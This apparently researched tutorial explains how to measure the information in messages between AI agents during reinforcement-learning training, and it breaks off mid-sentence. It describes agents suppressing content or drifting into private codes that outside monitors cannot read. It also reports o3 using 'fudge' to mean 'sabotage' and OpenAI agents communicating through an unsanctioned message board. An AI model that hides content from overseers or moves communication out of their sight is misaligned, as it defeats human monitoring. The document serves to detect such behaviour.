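# Measuring the information content of messages between AI agents during long training runs

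## What does it mean for a message between agents to carry information?

An AI agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many current agents run on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, and developers increasingly run them in teams where one agent plans, several search or write code, and another checks the result. The agents coordinate by sending each other messages, which are also people's most convenient record of what the team is doing. Measuring the information content of these messages means quantifying how much information they carry, determining who can extract it, and repeating the measurement as training changes the agents.

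### Senders, receivers and reward

The sender is the agent that produces a message, and the receiver is the agent that gets it. An outside reader is a person or model that sees the message but did not train with either of them.

Developers train teams of agents mostly by reinforcement learning. The agents attempt a task, a scoring rule turns the result into a number (the reward), and an update to the models' weights makes the choices that led to high reward more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A long run consists of many rollouts and updates, and developers save copies of the models, called checkpoints, along the way. Researchers can study how the messages change during training by giving an early checkpoint and a late one the same tasks and comparing the information in their messages.

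A simple example is a team of two agents, a scout and a worker. A target is in one of four rooms (north, east, south or west), each equally likely. The scout sees which room and sends one word. The worker hears the word and picks a room. Both get a reward of 1 if the worker picks the right room and 0 otherwise.

There are 24 ways to pair four words with four rooms, including the ordinary English one, and all of them earn the same reward as long as the scout and worker use the same pairing. A team that starts out in English has some reason to stay there, because if the scout switches alone, the worker goes to the wrong room and the reward falls. But if both switch together, as they can when copies of one model play both parts and every update changes both, the reward stays the same and gives them no reason to return to English.

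Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved a general version of this for single models that write out their reasoning and earn reward only for a correct final answer. Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer. The reward depends only on

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(y\mid x,z)\,\pi(z\mid x),$$

the chance of the right answer summed over every text that might come before it. The reasoning can therefore move arbitrarily far from human language while the reward holds steady or rises from checkpoint to checkpoint. Training by imitation of a fixed set of examples has no such freedom; there the drift has a finite upper bound. The theorem is about reasoning text, but a message between agents sits in the same place as $z$, between the question and the scored answer. It also says only what the reward permits. How far real training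 runs use the permission is a matter for experiments on language drift.

A task reward also doesn't keep messages informative beyond what the task needs. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, survey small neural networks that invent a code from scratch, and conclude that such agents settle on whatever code is sufficient. In one experiment they describe, a sender signalled which of two photographs was the target, with pictures from about 500 categories of object. When the researchers replaced the photographs with blobs of random noise, the agents did nearly as well. The symbols probably encoded a comparison of some shallow visual property of the two images, and evidently had never meant "dog" or "car". Likewise, if the scout also sees a fire in the target's room but the reward depends only on the room, mentioning the fire adds no reward,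 and any penalty on length counts against it.

Current language models respond strongly to a penalty on length. In the scenario from *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a field observer sees the symptoms of a fictional alien, a remote specialist holds the list of remedies, and every character they exchange uses up time. With a limit of 2,000 characters, the models kept to English. With a limit of 150 characters and a chance to agree on conventions between rounds, models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 moved to a shorthand that people could not follow. Their weights never changed, so they could already build a private code before any team training.

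### Counting in bits

Before the scout speaks, the worker faces four equally likely rooms. Entropy measures that uncertainty. For a room $R$ with probabilities $p(r)$,

$$H(R)=-\sum_r p(r)\log_2 p(r)=2\ \text{bits},$$

which here is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to pin the room down. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable, such as the message $M$, reduces uncertainty about another:

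$$I(R;M)=H(R)-H(R\mid M).$$

A scout's message carries 2 bits if the scout always names the right room, because that removes all the uncertainty, and 0 bits if the scout picks words at random.

Now let the scout name the right room 85% of the time and each wrong room 5% of the time. A worker that hears "north" should give north a probability of 0.85 and every other room 0.05. The uncertainty that remains is

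$$H(R\mid M)=-0.85\log_2 0.85-3\times 0.05\log_2 0.05\approx 0.20+0.65=0.85\ \text{bits}$$

The message carries about 1.15 of the 2 possible bits, so an error rate of 15% removes over two-fifths of the information. The loss is about 0.85 bits, and its match with the 85% accuracy is a coincidence.

The number of bits depends on the pattern of mistakes as well as the hit rate. If the same scout were still right 85% of the time but always named the next room clockwise when it was wrong, a worker that heard "north" would have only two candidate rooms left, and the message would carry about 1.39 bits.

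Mutual information measures how messages are used across many rollouts, so a single "north" has no number of bits by itself. It is also always about a particular variable, which whoever measures it has to choose. Messages can still carry 1.15 bits about the room after they stop carrying any information about the fire. For the four rooms, a simple method is to run a few thousand rollouts and count how often each word occurs with each room. Counting fails for messages that are paragraphs long because hardly any message occurs twice, so these need estimators for long text.

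### Dependence, action and understanding

The figure of 1.15 bits shows only that the word depends on what the scout saw. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) call this positive signalling, meaning that the message depends statistically on what the sender observed or is about to do. They use positive listening to mean that the receiver behaves differently because of the message. Senders can stay informative even when nobody listens. When Lowe and colleagues trained small agents on simple two-player games, the messages predicted the sender's next move but didn't change what the other player did. In the four-room example, the same would be true if the scout were truthful and the worker picked at random. The words would still carry 1.15 bits, and the worker would succeed 25% of the time.

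Whether an outside reader can understand a message is a separate question from how much information it carries, and the answer depends on the reader. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that encrypting a text can leave all of its information intact, in the sense defined above, but make it impractical to extract. Similarly, a message in French is useless to someone who reads only English.

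Suppose the scout shifts every name one room clockwise, saying "east" for north and "south" for east, and the worker shifts it back. The mutual information is still 1.15 bits, because relabelling the words changes none of the probabilities in the formula. The worker still succeeds 85% of the time, but an outside reader who takes the word at face value is right 5% of the time, far worse than a blind guess. This is an example of encoding, in which content still reaches the receiver but an outside reader can no longer extract it. Encoded words can look ordinary. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's model o3 consistently used "fudge" in its reasoning text to mean "sabotage".

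Suppression is the disappearance of content that messages used to carry. In the extreme case, the scout used to report the target's room truthfully but now says "north" whatever it sees. The mutual information between its message and the target's location is then zero, and an outside reader who takes the message literally is right only when the target happens to be in the north room. A scout that never learned to signal does not count, because suppression is a change between checkpoints. The terms "suppression" and "encoding" describe what has happened to the content and do not imply intent, since a penalty on long messages could produce either.

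The closest published analogues come from the reasoning text of single models. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) distinguishes encoded reasoning, in which the model writes in a private convention, from internalised reasoning, in which it works out the answer without writing down the steps. Encoded reasoning applies fairly directly to messages. Internalised reasoning is a looser match for suppression, because a single model still has access to the steps it doesn't write down. A worker has no access to what its scout leaves out of a message, so the team loses that content unless it reaches the worker some other way.

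### When the content takes another route

Suppose the scout says "north" every time but also leaves a note in a shared folder, and the worker reads the note. The success rate stays at 85% even though the message carries zero bits.

Lazaridou and Baroni collect several cases of this kind among small agents. Some pairs conveyed information by how many turns they took before ending the game, regardless of what the turns contained. In a negotiation game, self-interested agents coordinated only through their offers and made no meaningful use of the message channel.

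Language-model agents can communicate through many more channels. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) recounts an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. It also describes a public wiki where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts. These incidents show that measuring only one channel can miss a great deal of traffic, though neither shows that training reduced the information in an official channel.

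| Case | Word depends on the room | Worker acts on the word | Outside reader learns the room | Bits about the room | Worker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful scout | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.15 | 85% |
| Suppression (always "north") | No | Nothing to act on | No | 0 | 25% |
| Encoding (shifted names) | Yes | Yes | No, misled | 1.15 | 85% |
| Truthful scout, worker ignores it | Yes | No | Yes | 1.15 | 25% |
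| Suppression, content in a shared file | No | Nothing to act on | No | 0 | 85% |

Three of these teams succeed 85% of the time, but only one of them sends messages that a person could rely on. Mutual information distinguishes the team with the shared file, but it is 1.15 bits for both the encoding team and the truthful one.

### What agents send today, and what training rewards

Most teams of language models communicate in text, either in messages to one another or through a shared record and shared files. The teams can be large. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reports that Moonshot trained the lead agent of its Kimi K2.5 system to direct up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 coordinated steps. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but the public documents Zhang reviewed do not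 disclose whether either company trains the coordination itself.

A newer alternative to words is the latent message, which consists of a model's internal numbers that the receiver takes directly into its own computation. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen methods for doing this and describes their appeal in terms of capacity: one token of text, a word or a piece of one, conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while a single internal state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000. A message can carry far less information than its capacity allows, and either kind can carry at most 2 bits about the four rooms. Because a person cannot read a list of numbers, an ordinary outside reader cannot at first understand latent messages, and testing whether a receiver uses them takes different tools.

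Rewards for single messages are still rare. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, which runs to May 2026, two attach a training signal to individual messages, though the collection is hand-picked and so only a rough guide to the field. Later papers describe a similar pattern. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) that methods for choosing how agents in a team are connected mostly optimise final success and leave the flow of information between them unexamined. Wang, Zhao and colleagues wrote in *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (November 2026) that most team training still reduces a task outcome, or a judgment of the agents' interaction, to a single score. In their own method, an external model extracts facts from later messages and uses them to assign credit or blame to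 each token of an earlier one. This requires messages that an outsider can read.

Only one work in Zhang's collection estimates a message's value by comparing it with an alternative. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace one message with another, let the rest of the team finish the task, and compare the rewards. This gives a scout a direct incentive to send informative messages, whereas a score shared by the whole team gives only a weak one. The scout still has no incentive to make its messages readable, because one that shifts every name one room clockwise earns the same credit as one that speaks plainly, as long as the worker knows the shift.

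## How many bits does a message carry about its sender?

When agents choose from a handful of words, measuring mutual information takes little more than a tally of rollouts. Paragraph-length messages require a different method that uses the probabilities a language model assigns to text. Both methods measure only positive signalling, because neither uses any information about the receiver.

### Tallying words

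A common tally-based measure is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and the action $a$ that the same agent takes next:

$$SC=\sum_a\sum_m p(a,m)\log_2\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

Lowe and colleagues take the probabilities from the counts in each epoch of training. Suppose the scout itself turns left or right after speaking, and 100 rollouts come out like this:

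| | Turns left | Turns right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "left" | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Says "right" | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the words had nothing to do with the turns, each of the four cells would hold about 25 rollouts. The cells with 40 contribute $0.4\log_2(0.4/0.25)\approx 0.27$ bits each, and the cells with 10 contribute $0.1\log_2(0.1/0.25)\approx -0.13$ bits each. The total is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1.

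A scout that always turns left has a speaker consistency of zero whatever it says, because its messages can't reduce uncertainty about an action that is already certain. It might still be reporting the target's room perfectly. To measure that content, a researcher has to replace the action with the room in the formula. The tally also averages over situations. If the scout names each room relative to the last one ("one clockwise"), every word occurs equally often with every room, so the table shows 0 bits, even though a worker that remembers the last room learns the new one exactly. Separate tables for each previous room would recover the 2 bits. Speaker consistency can also be high when messages have no effect on the other player, as Lowe and colleagues found in some games.

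Context independence measures how closely a code resembles a dictionary with one word per concept. For each concept $c$, such as a room or a colour, take the word $m^c$ that points to it most strongly. Then multiply the share of the time that the sender uses this word for the concept by the share of the time that the word means the concept, and average over concepts:

$$CI=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c}p(m^c\mid c)\,p(c\mid m^c),\qquad m^c=\arg\max_m p(c\mid m)$$

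A perfect dictionary has a context independence of 1. A scout that uses two names interchangeably for each room scores 0.5, although its messages carry the full 2 bits. Another scout that says "north" for both north and east and "south" for the other two rooms also scores 0.5, but its messages carry only 1 bit. A scout that says "north" every time still scores 0.25, although its messages carry 0 bits. The measure also requires a list of concepts drawn up in advance.

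Many researchers report message entropy, usually the uncertainty about the word when the input is known, $H(M\mid R)$. This is zero for a scout that always names the right room and zero for one that always says "north". The entropy of the words overall, $H(M)$, fails in a different place, since it is 2 bits both for a truthful scout and for one that picks words at random. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information, which is 2 bits for the truthful scout and 0 both for the one that always says "north" and for the one that picks at random:

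$$I(R;M)=H(M)-H(M\mid R)$$

Lowe and colleagues point out that entropy alone does not show that agents are signalling or listening. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications on invented codes and sets out the field's metrics in one notation, partly because such measures had been misused.

### Small samples overstate the information

Suppose there are two rooms and two words, the scout picks its word at random, and there are only two rollouts. The true mutual information is 0. But in a quarter of such experiments, the two rollouts happen to have different rooms and different words, so the table of counts shows a perfect code worth 1 bit. In the rest, the estimate is 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, with no negative errors to offset the positive ones, because mutual information computed from a table of counts is never below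 zero.

For larger tables, the average excess when words and rooms are unrelated is roughly

$$\frac{(|R|-1)(|M|-1)}{2n\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

with $n$ rollouts, $|R|$ rooms and $|M|$ words. Four rooms, four words and 100 rollouts give an excess of about 0.06 bits, which hardly matters. With 200 words, even 1,000 rollouts leave an excess of about 0.4 bits. If the agents' vocabulary grows during training, the estimate can therefore rise while the content stays the same or shrinks. Two precautions help: use the same number of rollouts at every checkpoint, and recompute the estimate after shuffling which message goes with which room. Shuffling destroys any real connection but leaves most of the bias, so it gives a baseline to subtract.

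No baseline can correct the estimate when every message is unique. Each paragraph then occurs with exactly one room, as it would in a perfect code, so the estimate is the full 2 bits even if the scout writes at random. Shuffled data also give 2 bits. The estimate therefore can't detect suppression, even when it is complete.

### Scoring a message under other inputs

A language model gives a probability to any text, token by token, in light of what precedes it. Nobody has to wait for a message to recur, because the model can supply the probability that it would have written the same message after a different input. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, built an estimator on this for pairs of models in which one, the compressor, summarises a long document and the other, the predictor, answers a question from the summary. It starts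 from an equivalent form of the definition, for an input $X$ and a message $Z$:

$$I(X;Z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(z\mid x)}{p(z)}\right]$$

The numerator is the message's probability under the input that produced it. The denominator is its probability averaged over every input the sender might have had. Nobody can sum over all possible documents, so He and colleagues average over $N$ sampled ones. With $M$ messages $z_{ij}$ written for each input $x_i$, the estimate is

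$$\hat I=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log_2\frac{p(z_{ij}\mid x_i)}{\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}p(z_{ij}\mid x_l)}$$

We calculate this by scoring each message under its own input and under all $N$ inputs, dividing the first score by the average of the $N$ scores, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results over all messages.

The four rooms provide a check. When the 85% scout names the right room, the word has a probability of 0.85 given that room and 0.25 on average, so the log ratio is $\log_2 3.4\approx 1.77$. When the scout errs, the ratio is $0.05/0.25$ and its logarithm is about $-2.32$. The average, weighted by 85% and 15%, is 1.15 bits, the same as before. Individual log ratios can be negative, and only their average estimates the information.

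With $N$ inputs, the estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 N$ bits, which is 6 bits for 64 inputs. The average in the denominator includes the message's own input, so it is at least $p(z_{ij}\mid x_i)/N$. The ratio is therefore at most $N$.

Suppose a sender's messages carry 20 bits, enough to sort inputs into about a million equally likely classes. Among 64 inputs, it is very unlikely that any two fall into the same class, and the estimate is 6.0 bits, the ceiling for 64 inputs. If training then cuts the content to 8 bits, or 256 classes, a few of the 64 inputs share a class and the estimate falls to about 5.8. The 12-bit loss lowers the estimate by only about 0.2 bits, a change that sampling noise would hide in practice. Raising the ceiling to 8 bits requires 256 inputs, and raising it to 20 requires more than a million, while the number of scores grows with the square of the number of inputs.

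Even below the ceiling, the estimate tends to be too low. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) proves that an estimate of this form, with exact probabilities, is on average no higher than the true value. The estimator that He and colleagues call unbiased therefore cannot be unbiased when the true value is above $\log_2 N$. Poole and colleagues also give an upper bound, which differs only in leaving the message's own input out of the denominator. When the two bounds are close together, they give a narrow range for the true value. With few inputs, the upper bound is of little use. For a batch containing each of the four rooms once, it is 3.07 bits, which is more than any message about four rooms can carry.

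### No method guarantees more

The ceiling applies to other formulas too. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018), McAllester and Stratos considered any method that takes $n$ samples and gives a lower bound on the true mutual information with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution. They proved that with 50 or more samples, the bound will be at most $2\ln n+5$ nats at least 96% of the time. A nat is about 1.44 bits.

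The proof uses the birthday problem. If $n$ messages are all different, the sender's repertoire may be unlimited, or its size may be some fixed multiple of $n^2$. Repeats are unlikely in both cases, so the samples look alike. A method whose lower bound must hold in both cases therefore can't return more than the mutual information possible with the smaller repertoire. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, which for that repertoire is only about $2\ln n$ nats plus a constant. Any such method would need more than $2^{96}$ samples to certify 200 bits.

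McAllester and Stratos also treat a case closer to the batch estimator, in which the analyst knows exactly how inputs and messages go together but can only sample each separately. The guarantee in this case cannot exceed $\ln n$, the same limit as before. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the consequence that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the information.

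The theorems concern guarantees that hold for every possible distribution, so an estimator without such a guarantee can report large values and may well be accurate. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating two entropies and subtracting them. For messages between agents, this would mean training one model to predict the messages alone and another to predict them given the sender's input. The estimate is the first model's average loss minus the second's, in bits per message. It has no upper limit, and in synthetic experiments it did better than the estimators that give lower bounds. But it can err in either direction, because a weak first model raises it and a weak second model lowers it. If the quality of either model changes between checkpoints, a trend in the estimate may reflect that change rather than a change in the messages.

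### When nobody has the sender's probabilities

Some developers do not expose a model's probabilities, and some senders have none that anyone can compute. Variational estimators train a separate network, called a critic, to give high scores $T(x,z)$ to real pairs of input and message and low scores to mismatched pairs. One of them, MINE, adjusts the critic to make the following as large as possible:

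$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T(x,z)]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\left[e^{T(x,z)}\right]$$

Computed exactly, this never exceeds the mutual information in nats, and the best possible critic reaches it. The trouble is in the second term. A rare mismatched pair with a very high score can dominate an average of exponentials, and a modest sample usually misses that pair. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that for a close relative of MINE called NWJ the variance with a perfect critic is at least

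$$\frac{e^{I}-1}{n}$$

and that MINE approaches the same limit for large $n$. At 6 bits $e^I$ is 64, so 64 samples leave a standard deviation of about 1 nat, or 1.4 bits. At 20 bits the same precision takes about a million samples.

InfoNCE, a contrastive estimator, compares each real pair with the other inputs in its batch. It is much steadier, but it brings back the $\log n$ ceiling, which biases its estimates downward. Estimators without the ceiling have less bias but more variance, so they are about right on average but erratic. Replacing InfoNCE's critic with the sender's own probabilities gives the batch estimator of He and colleagues. For following a training run, a steady error does less harm than an erratic one, provided the message's information content stays well below the ceiling.

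Intermediate designs can adjust the balance between bias and variance, but they still trade one for the other. Poole and colleagues blend InfoNCE with NWJ through a setting $\alpha$, which raises the ceiling from $\log K$ to $\log(K/\alpha)$ for a batch of $K$. With 64 inputs and $\alpha=0.01$ the ceiling is 12.6 bits, but the variance is higher. On simulated data with a known answer, none of the estimators they tried was both accurate and steady when the mutual information was high. Song and Ermon's SMILE limits the critic's scores in the troublesome second term to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, and *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) treats $\tau$ as the setting that trades bias for variance. InfoNCE-anchor, a recent contrastive variant from *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025), behaves with very large batches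 like a bound that interpolates between those of MINE and NWJ.

Song and Ermon also propose checks that don't require knowing the true answer. An estimate should be zero for unrelated variables, should not rise when part of the data is discarded, and should double for two independent copies of the same problem. On images, no estimator they tested passed all three. Methods that model the probabilities themselves did badly when the information was low, and methods that train a critic did badly when it was high. The same checks can be applied to messages by shuffling them, deleting half of each one, or joining the messages from two unrelated rollouts. Shuffling matters most when testing for suppression, because an estimator that gives 1 bit for shuffled messages cannot show that real ones carry no information.

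### Bits in real summaries

He et al. tested the batch estimator on text that ordinary language models wrote for each other. They compared compressors from the Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 families, from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, with the question supplied to the model in every score. They did not train the models together or compare checkpoints. For patient records (LongHealth), company filings (FinanceBench) and scientific papers (QASPER), they took 20 documents and 20 summaries of each, giving 400 messages, 8,000 scores and a ceiling of $\log 20$, which is 4.3 bits. The paper labels its values as bits but draws the ceiling at the natural logarithm, so the values appear to be in nats. Multiplying them by 1.44 would convert them to bits.

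Larger compressors wrote more informative summaries. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model produced text 4.6 times shorter than the 1.5-billion-parameter version, with 5.5 times as much mutual information per token, and the predictor's answers were 1.6 times as accurate. If both ratios describe the same summaries, total information grew only about 1.2-fold, and most of the gain per token came from brevity. Total bits and bits per token therefore need separate curves, especially in a training run that penalizes length. If a message shrinks from 200 tokens to 20 while its content falls from 4 bits to 2, it loses half its information, but its bits per token rise fivefold.

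The estimates also tracked usefulness. On web pages from the FineWeb collection, He and colleagues measured the perplexity of the correct answer given the summary, which is higher when a separate Llama model assigns that answer a lower probability. Summaries with more mutual information tended to give lower perplexity. For Llama compressors on questions whose answers are in the page, the correlation was $-0.84$, which accounts for about 71% of the variance. This correlation is across models of different sizes, and it could be weaker across checkpoints of one model.

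The largest Qwen and Gemma compressors reached the ceiling on the patient records, and models of only 3 billion parameters did so on the company filings. He and colleagues saw this mainly where the documents differed greatly from one another. This follows from the formula, because a summary reaches the ceiling as soon as it shows which of the 20 documents it came from, and a name may be enough for that. In one of their examples, a compressor had to summarise a patient's record for a question about a heart procedure in May 1995. The summary gave the patient's name and described a urinary operation in 2020, but didn't mention the heart. It would probably still identify its record among 20. In a third of the compressor errors that He and colleagues classified, the summary similarly lacked the answer.

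The remedy is to choose inputs that suit the content being measured. A test of whether messages still mention the fire can use pairs of inputs that are identical except for the fire. A yes-or-no fact carries at most 1 bit, so even a small batch is enough to measure it, and a scout that still names the room but no longer mentions the fire scores zero.

Sampling noise can push an estimate slightly below zero, and He and colleagues set such values to zero. This is harmless for a strong signal but adds a small upward bias when the content has almost vanished, so a monitor should keep the raw values. They also found that models of 1 to 3 billion parameters could give high probabilities to nonsensical strings of tokens, so for most of their estimates they took the scores from a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters in a different family from the compressor. The choice of scoring model becomes critical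 when agents might invent a code.

### Versions for use during training

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) applies almost the same calculation to agents' reasoning text during training. This text can settle into templates that vary in wording but no longer depend on the problem. All the experiments involve one agent at a time. For messages, the sender's text would replace the reasoning, and everything the sender had read would replace the problem.

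A training batch holds $P$ prompts with $G$ texts written for each. The model in training scores every text under every prompt:

$$L_{i,k,j}=\log p_\theta(Z_{i,k}\mid X_j)$$

Here $Z_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th text written for prompt $i$. Retrieval accuracy is the share of texts whose own prompt gets the highest score:

$$\text{Acc}=\frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\mathbf 1\left[\arg\max_j L_{i,k,j}=i\right]$$

If the texts don't depend on the prompts, accuracy falls to chance, $1/P$, which is 1.6% with 64 prompts and 12.5% with the 8 prompts used in the main runs. This fixed floor makes accuracy easy to interpret, but accuracy is a coarse measure. The scout that errs at random and the scout that errs to the next room clockwise both have a retrieval accuracy of 85%, but the first scout's messages carry 1.15 bits and the second's carry 1.39.

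The per-token estimate divides the log ratio for each text by its length $|Z_{i,k}|$:

$$\hat I_{\text{token}}=\frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|}\left[L_{i,k,i}-\log\frac1P\sum_j e^{L_{i,k,j}}\right]$$

Without the division by token count, this is the batch estimator of He and colleagues, with $P$ inputs and $G$ messages per input. The division stops long texts from dominating the average, but it also makes the maximum score depend on length. With 8 prompts, a 100-token text can score at most 0.03 bits per token and a 50-token text at most 0.06. Scores can therefore rise just because the texts get shorter.

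For continuous monitoring, Wang and colleagues divide the per-token difference by a running measure of spread. At each step $t$ they compute $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$, the standard deviation across the batch of the average-prompt scores (the second term in the brackets, per token), and update

$$\sigma_t=0.9\,\sigma_{t-1}+0.1\,\sigma_{\text{batch}}$$

They then divide the estimate by $\sigma_t+0.001$. The running average damps jumps between batches and keeps values on a similar scale. However, a change in the spread can change the result even when the information stays constant, so it makes sense to plot the undivided estimate as well. In their runs, retrieval accuracy fell before task success did.

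### Whose probabilities?

Wang and colleagues take the scores from the model that wrote the text, whereas He and colleagues mostly take them from a different model. The choice may matter little for plain English. On the patient records, He and colleagues tried three outside models and found curves of the same shape at different heights. They used the compressors' own probabilities for Qwen-3, and those estimates showed similar trends. But none of these senders had a private code. Neither paper tests the formula on encoded messages, so what follows is reasoning from the formula.

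Let $q$ be the probabilities from an outside model. For a fixed set of equally likely inputs, the average log ratio computed with $q$ is

$$I(X;Z)-\mathbb{E}_z\left[D\big(p(x\mid z)\,\|\,q(x\mid z)\big)\right]$$

$D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far the outside model's probabilities for the input are from the correct ones. It is never negative, so using an outside model can never raise the result above the mutual information. With the sender's own probabilities, $D$ is zero and the result equals the mutual information, including any part that only a partner could decode.

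Suppose the outside model takes every word at face value and expects an 85% reliable scout:

| What the scout does | Scored by the sender | Scored by the outside model |
|---|---|---|
| Names the room truthfully | 1.15 bits | 1.15 bits |
| Always says "north" | 0 bits | −1.30 bits |
| Shifts every name one room clockwise | 1.15 bits | −2.12 bits |

Encoding lowers only the outside score, while suppression lowers both the outside score and the sender's score, so using the two together distinguishes cases that either would miss alone. Negative values show that a reader who trusted the messages would do worse than by guessing. Setting these values to zero, as He and colleagues do, would hide this.

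A lower score from the outside model doesn't by itself prove that the agents have invented a code. The outside model may be weak or lack background knowledge that the sender used, and either could lower its score from the first checkpoint on. A gap that grows over training is stronger evidence than a constant one, though harder tasks could also widen it. A frozen copy of the sender from the start of training is a sensible outside model, because it has similar abilities but none of the conventions that arise later.

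The sender's score must use the probabilities from which the sender drew the message, including the effect of the sampling temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens more or less dominant. He et al. generated most summaries at a temperature of 0.7, so scores not adjusted for temperature would describe a slightly different sender. The nonsense that small models tend to produce still carries information in the formal sense if it depends on the input, even if no reader can use it.

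Private reasoning makes the probability of a message harder to compute. Many current models think at length before they write a message, so its probability given the input is a sum over every train of thought that might have led to it. Scoring the message without any reasoning measures a different sender, one that writes without thinking first. Keeping the original reasoning while swapping the input is no better, since that reasoning may already contain the answer. A rough remedy is to sample several trains of thought for each input and average the message's probability across them, but this average can be very noisy when only a few trains of thought make the message likely.

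### New information in each turn

Agents usually exchange several messages, and the later ones repeat things. If the scout says "north" and then says it again, adding up the two messages gives 2.30 bits about a location that has only 2 bits of uncertainty. A fair count credits each message only with what it adds to the earlier ones:

$$I(X;Z_1,\ldots,Z_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(X;Z_t\mid Z_1,\ldots,Z_{t-1})$$

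Repeating a report verbatim adds no information. But if the scout looks again independently, with the same 85% reliability, its new report adds 0.42 bits, because agreement makes the worker more confident and disagreement reveals a possible mistake.

In *Quantifying Information Gain and Redundancy in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Gorle, Yadav and Weissman define information gain per turn as the number of new bits in each response. They also report a token waste ratio, the fraction of a response that is redundant given the conversation so far. They studied conversations with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3 70B, which are all now old models and were not trained in a team. The gain per turn shrank when no new information came in, and waste rose when the models always chose their most probable next token. Switching to unrelated questions did not reduce the gain compared with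 starting a new conversation. A falling gain can therefore be normal when there is nothing new left to report, so checkpoints are comparable only at the same turn and with the same supply of new facts.

He et al. ran a small experiment in which a predictor with 405 billion parameters could send follow-up questions to a compressor with 3 billion. A second round raised the mutual information between the record and the accumulated text, but a third did not raise it further.

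With the batch estimator, the gain at turn $t$ is the estimate for the conversation through turn $t$ minus the estimate through turn $t-1$. The ceiling of $\log_2 N$ applies to the whole conversation, so if the first message identifies the input among the $N$ candidates, the measured gain is zero at every later turn, however much that turn adds. This problem does not arise when the inputs share everything the early messages contain and differ only in what a later message should report.

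## Does the receiver act on the message?

A scout's message can carry two bits about the target's room while the worker that receives it picks a room at random. Checking whether a receiver's actions go together with its messages is an unreliable test of whether it uses them, because the two can match when the receiver ignores the messages and look unrelated when it follows every one.

### How a correlation can mislead

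Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one agent's message and another agent's next action. Researchers compute it like speaker consistency, from a tally over many rollouts, but use the receiver's action instead of the sender's. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) used it in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* to check whether agents in simulated games were coordinating through their messages.

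Suppose both agents can see a sign that shows the target's room. The scout reads it aloud, but the worker ignores the scout and follows the sign. The scout's message matches the room the worker enters in every rollout, so instantaneous coordination is 2 bits, even though silencing the scout would not change the worker's actions. Lowe and colleagues treat a positive value as sufficient evidence of listening, which is correct only if the message and the action have no common cause. The same objection applies to *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which measures listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it receives.

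Now suppose the worker opens rooms by pressing one of four numbered buttons, and the wiring between buttons and rooms changes at random before every rollout. Only the worker sees the wiring diagram. When it hears "north", it looks up the button for the north room and presses it. Across rollouts, every word occurs equally often with every button, so instantaneous coordination is 0 bits even if the worker follows every word. Lowe and colleagues give a similar example, a game in which the payoffs change every round and one player truthfully announces its move. The other player chooses the best reply, but that reply can differ between rounds with the same announcement, and the differences average out in the tally.

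### Changing the message and nothing else

The causal influence of communication (CIC) replaces the tally with an experiment. Peters and colleagues credit two groups with introducing it independently: Jaques and colleagues, who used it to reward agents, and Lowe and colleagues, who used it as a measurement. For the worker, the calculation goes like this:

1. Fix one situation $s$, meaning everything the worker sees and remembers apart from the scout's message.
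2. Put each possible word in the message's place, one at a time, and record the probability that the worker then chooses each room.
3. Give each word a weight $p(m)$ and compute the mutual information between word and action within this one situation.
4. Repeat for many situations and average the results.

In symbols, the third step is

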